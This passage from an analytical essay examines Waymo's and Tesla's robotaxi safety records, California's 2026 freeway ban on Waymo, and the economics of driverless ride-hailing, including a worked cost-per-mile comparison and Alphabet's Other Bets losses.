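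The average driver may also be too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says there is not enough public data to compare its cars with taxi drivers or with sober drivers only. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, that also compared its cars with newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars, so modern safety equipment doesn't explain its advantage. How Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver remains an open question, but the drivers already on a city's streets are the right benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis would make those streets safer.

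The best outside check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes from the federal reports, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

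The injury result is very close to Waymo's own, although the researchers used a different method and an earlier period. Their check is not completely independent, because the mileage and crash reports come from Waymo. The researchers also found a smaller advantage in minor crashes. Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

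Deaths are too rare to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. About 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, there would be three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and a single bad crash would change the comparison considerably. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Zipper (2026) answered the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". That is still correct for deaths, but the evidence on injuries on city streets has become strong.

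None of this can be extended to Tesla. Its robotaxi record is much smaller, many of the miles had a monitor or driver in the car, and the company does not publish driverless mileage as Waymo does. Early press estimates put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with monitors on board, but these estimates are rough because comparable mileage isn't available. Tesla's safety figures for Full Self-Driving don't show how well its cars drive without human help, because that system only assists a driver. Senator Markey's office has also questioned how Tesla counts crashes that happen just after the system switches off. Tesla includes those within five seconds, while the federal reporting rule uses 30.

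### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo's good crash record comes from surface streets, but its most serious recent trouble was on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

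Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It paused freeway driving in its other markets too, but its cars kept running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that the company had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas.

Funk's 2019 warning was about covering every contingency, but roadworks are a common one, and Waymo knew about the problem. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that its cars drove into freeway construction zones on May 18, after which the state imposed restrictions and Waymo took corrective action. In June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to prevent a recurrence. The November incidents show that those measures were not enough. Waymo had to halt freeway rides in California for the second time in 2026, according to Potter's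 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

This is the best evidence for Funk's view that the last few percentage points are the hardest. Crash statistics don't include a car that drives among construction workers and hits nobody. Funk thought such situations would keep the cars from matching human drivers, but on city streets Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than people do. The freeway ban will last until Waymo convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

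## Can robotaxis make money?

Funk's economic argument begins with ride-hailing, which was popular but kept losing money. According to his 2019 essay, the large ride-hailing companies lost more than $7 billion in 2018. He thought companies with the same costs as a taxi firm could earn more only by raising fares or cutting drivers' pay.

Cheaper phones brought in more customers, but they didn't let a driver carry more passengers in an hour. Human Transit's *Maybe Apps Are Not Transforming the Urban Transport Business* similarly argues that most of the cost of a trip is the time it takes to drive the passenger and then travel empty to the next one, and an app shortens neither. Uber and Lyft competed so hard with each other that whatever they did save went into slightly lower fares.

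A driverless car is the obvious way around this argument. In 2014 Uber's Travis Kalanick said that "when there's no other dude in the car", a ride would cost less than owning a vehicle. The remark appears in *The economics of self-driving taxis* (2025), a blog post based on an Economist article.

### Uber's losses and its later profits

Funk compares cumulative losses with Amazon's $3 billion because, as he explained in the Mind Matters interview, people often tell him that Amazon lost money too. *How Far Will Unicorn Share Prices Fall?* (2022), published in Mind Matters, puts Uber's cumulative losses at $29.1 billion. In it, Funk also showed that such losses are hard to earn back, since a company whose cumulative losses equal one year's revenue would need ten years of 10% profits to erase them. By his count, 56% of 140 former unicorns had cumulative losses at least equal to a year's revenue.

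His totals for Uber vary a lot, however. In March 2021, he wrote "more than $30 billion" in *The Crisis of Venture Capital* (Funk, 2021). A later article he wrote with Smith, quoted in Mind Matters (2021), gave $22 billion. By January 2022 his figure was $24.5 billion, according to Mind Matters (2022).

Most of the jump from there to $29.1 billion probably came from Uber's investments rather than its rides. Uber lost $5.9 billion in the first quarter of 2022 (Fortune, 2022). About $5.5 billion of that was a fall in the value of its shares in four other companies, including Aurora, which had taken over Uber's self-driving unit, according to Wolf Street's *How Uber Lost $5.5 billion on 4 SPAC & IPO Stocks* (2022).

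Judging a company by its cumulative losses also treats those losses too much like debt. Funk imagined Uber paying 10% interest on almost $25 billion of them, or $2.5 billion a year. But shareholders funded much of that loss, and Uber owes them no interest. Cumulative losses show how much a business has cost its investors so far, but not whether the next ride will make money.

Uber's rides did eventually make money. The company reported its first full-year operating profit in 2023, of about $1.1 billion, followed by $2.8 billion in 2024. Its net profit for 2024 was $9.9 billion, but about $6.4 billion of that was a one-off tax benefit. By then Uber had sold its self-driving unit and its Southeast Asian business, raised its once heavily subsidised fares, and built up food delivery and advertising.

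These profits count against Funk's doubts that companies with such large losses could recover. They count much less against his 2019 argument, which allowed for profits from higher fares. It is harder to tell how much of the profit came from drivers, because their real earnings depend on their expenses and on how long they wait between trips. Uber was still far short of Funk's standard, since its net profits for 2023 and 2024 total only about 40% of $29.1 billion. Uber became profitable with human drivers, after giving up the technology it had called the key to its future profits. On that point, Funk and Smith's criticism of Uber looks stronger now than in 2021.

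### What replaces the driver

Funk and Smith say much less about the cost of driverless cars, and neither seems to have published a cost per mile. Funk came closest in 2024, when he complained about workers in the background. His complaint implies that a company may still be paying people to do the job it says it has automated.

An Uber driver usually also supplies the car, insures it, cleans it and keeps it running. A robotaxi company that owns its cars has to pay for all of this itself, as well as for the expensive sensors the cars need. Lux Research's *The Economics of Robotaxis* (2022) therefore includes maintenance, insurance, charging and remote staff in its break-even price per mile.

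Much of the remaining work takes place in depots. At a Waymo depot that Lyft runs in Nashville, former Lyft drivers inspect, charge and clean the cars and check the tyre pressure. A second depot there, Waymo's largest yet, was to open in October 2026 with about 70 full-time workers, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). Fortune (2024) gave the cost of such staff as one reason backers turned away from robotaxis.

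To expand, Waymo has to pay for detailed mapping of each new area before it earns any fares there, so Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped* describes the main obstacle as economic rather than technical. Waymo also pays for every mile its cars drive without passengers, while an Uber driver often absorbs that cost in unpaid time and fuel.

### A cost per mile

How much a robotaxi saves on labor depends on how many cars share each remote worker. Suppose a car averages 15 miles an hour. A driver who earns $25 an hour then costs $1.67 a mile. A remote worker who earns $30 an hour costs $2 a mile if every car needs its own, but only $0.10 if 20 cars share one.

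Suppose too that an ordinary car costs $30,000, a robotaxi costs $120,000, and both last 300,000 miles. The ordinary car then costs $0.10 a mile and the robotaxi $0.40. Suppose also that 70 depot workers, each earning $25 an hour, look after 200 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year. That adds $0.35 a mile. The number of depot workers comes from Nashville, but the number of robotaxis and the other figures are assumptions.

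| Assumed case | Driver or remote worker | Depot staff | Vehicle | Total per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car with a driver | $1.67 | None | $0.10 | $1.77 |
| Robotaxi, 20 cars per remote worker | $0.10 | $0.35 | $0.40 | $0.85 |
| Robotaxi, one car per remote worker | $2.00 | $0.35 | $0.40 | $2.75 |
| Robotaxi, 20 cars per remote worker, but lasting only 100,000 miles | $0.10 | $0.35 | $1.20 | $1.65 |

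Energy, insurance, mapping and software would add to these costs. Even so, when each remote worker handles very few cars, the number of cars per worker clearly determines whether a robotaxi costs more than a car with a driver. A robotaxi with its own remote worker costs almost $1 a mile more. With two cars per worker, the costs are about equal. Beyond 20, adding more cars per worker saves hardly anything. Waymo's roughly 70 agents for 3,000 cars would cost about $0.05 a mile, or $0.09 if half the cars were parked.

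The hidden workers Funk writes about would make robotaxis uneconomical only if the cars needed nearly constant attention. At Waymo's staffing levels, how many miles each car drives before Waymo replaces it matters more. If a robotaxi lasts only 100,000 miles, because it wears out or its sensors become obsolete, the saving falls from $0.92 a mile to $0.12.

Empty trips raise the cost further. If passengers are on board for 60% of the miles, a cost of $0.85 per mile driven becomes $1.42 per mile with a passenger. Ordinary Ubers drive empty too, so empty miles don't remove the robotaxi's advantage, but a company that ignores them will set its fares too low.

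### Waymo's fares and losses

Waymo has charged more than its rivals and still won customers. In spring 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that the average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, compared with $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. By the end of the year the gap had narrowed, with Waymo at $19.69, Uber at $17.47 and Lyft at $15.47. According to Contrary Research, robotaxis had matched Lyft's share of the San Francisco market by December 2024. *The economics of self-driving taxis* reported that Waymo may have had over a fifth of the market by autumn 2025.

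That is good for revenue but the opposite of what Kalanick promised. A 2016 report by McKinsey and Bloomberg New Energy Finance predicted that driverless taxis could cost passengers 67 cents a mile by 2025. *Will the Cost of a “Self-Driving Taxi” Really Be Sixty-Seven Cents* (Strether, 2016) questioned the figure. At that price, $20 would buy a trip of about 30 miles, and San Francisco is about seven miles across.

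Alphabet, which owns Google and most of Waymo, does not publish Waymo's revenue or losses. It combines them with those of other ventures, such as the drone company Wing, in a division called Other Bets. In the third quarter of 2026, the division took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

At 500,000 rides a week and $20 a ride, Waymo would take in about $130 million a quarter, a little over a third of the division's revenue. This is only a rough guess, because fares differ between cities and Uber presumably keeps part of the fare where customers book through its app. The division's revenue grew by only 8% in a year, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Waymo's rides probably grew much faster, so the division's total is a poor guide to how Waymo is doing.

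The losses are even harder to divide. If Waymo accounted for all $2.05 billion, it would be losing about $315 per ride. The true figure must be lower, because other ventures lose money too, and much of Waymo's spending goes to research and new cities rather than current rides. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the company can tell whether an extra ride in San Francisco makes or loses money.

These losses are enormous by Funk's standard. Other Bets lost $1.80 billion in the second quarter, according to the Japanese investment blog Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算* (2026), so in six months the division lost more than Amazon had at its peak. But Alphabet made an operating profit of about $40.6 billion in the third quarter even after absorbing the division's loss, so it can keep funding Waymo as long as it wants. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work after spending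 more than $10 billion, and expected to save $1 billion a year by restructuring the company, according to Fortune (2024).

Waymo has also raised money from outside investors, including in a $16 billion funding round in February 2026 that valued it at $126 billion. That is about 240 times the annual revenue estimated above, so these investors are betting that the business will grow far larger. Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of Waymo it owns. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* put the stake at around 75% after the 2024 round, but that figure depends on an assumption about how much of the round Alphabet itself funded.

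### Would more and cheaper cars help?

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview that companies such as Waymo had few cars on the road roughly "because they're not economical". He meant both the initial investment and the cost of running each car, and expected making the service profitable to be "a slog". He also suspected that remote staff did more than people realised, which is close to Funk's view.

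Karpathy admitted he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo. He also thought Tesla's approach would scale better, so he wasn't predicting that robotaxis would never make money. But his inference from the size of the fleet is reasonable. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, in addition to the minivans, and by August 2025 it had about 2,000 cars in service. If each car had been making good money, Waymo would have had a strong reason to add more. Regulation and caution about safety could also explain the small fleet, which has nearly doubled since then.

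The companies expect cheaper vehicles to improve the economics of robotaxis. Waymo does not publish the price of its cars, but Social Capital's *Learn With Me*, an investor's briefing, puts it at $75,000 to $120,000, compared with roughly $25,000 for a Tesla. The difference is largely due to sensors. A Waymo has 40, while a Tesla has eight cameras. Waymo's newest system uses 13 cameras, down from 29. Musk has promised a Cybercab for less than $30,000, though its software would have to make up for the missing sensors.

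In the worked example, cutting the price of the robotaxi from $120,000 to $30,000 saves $0.30 a mile. That is less than the $0.35 a mile for depot staff, who have to clean a cheap car as often as an expensive one. A company can reduce the staffing cost with better-organised depots or more automation, but it won't fall just because the fleet grows.

Growth would spread Waymo's software costs over more rides, but Waymo would need a great many more. If it accounts for $1.5 billion of the quarterly loss, all of it fixed costs, and each ride contributes $5 towards them, it would need 300 million rides a quarter to break even, about 46 times as many as now. Cutting back on research and expansion would lower that number considerably, but it would also slow the growth that is supposed to make Waymo profitable.

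Cheaper robotaxis would help Waymo's competitors too. Once several companies in a city no longer pay drivers, each can undercut the others, and the saved wages go to passengers as lower fares, much as Uber's and Lyft's early savings did. Obi found that Tesla's rides in the San Francisco area averaged only $8.17 at the end of 2025, although there were few of them and a person still sat in the driver's seat. Robotaxis may eventually also have to compete with privately owned automated cars, whose owners wouldn't pay a driver either. *Regulating Robotaxis* treats the comparison with these cars as separate from the one with ordinary cars.
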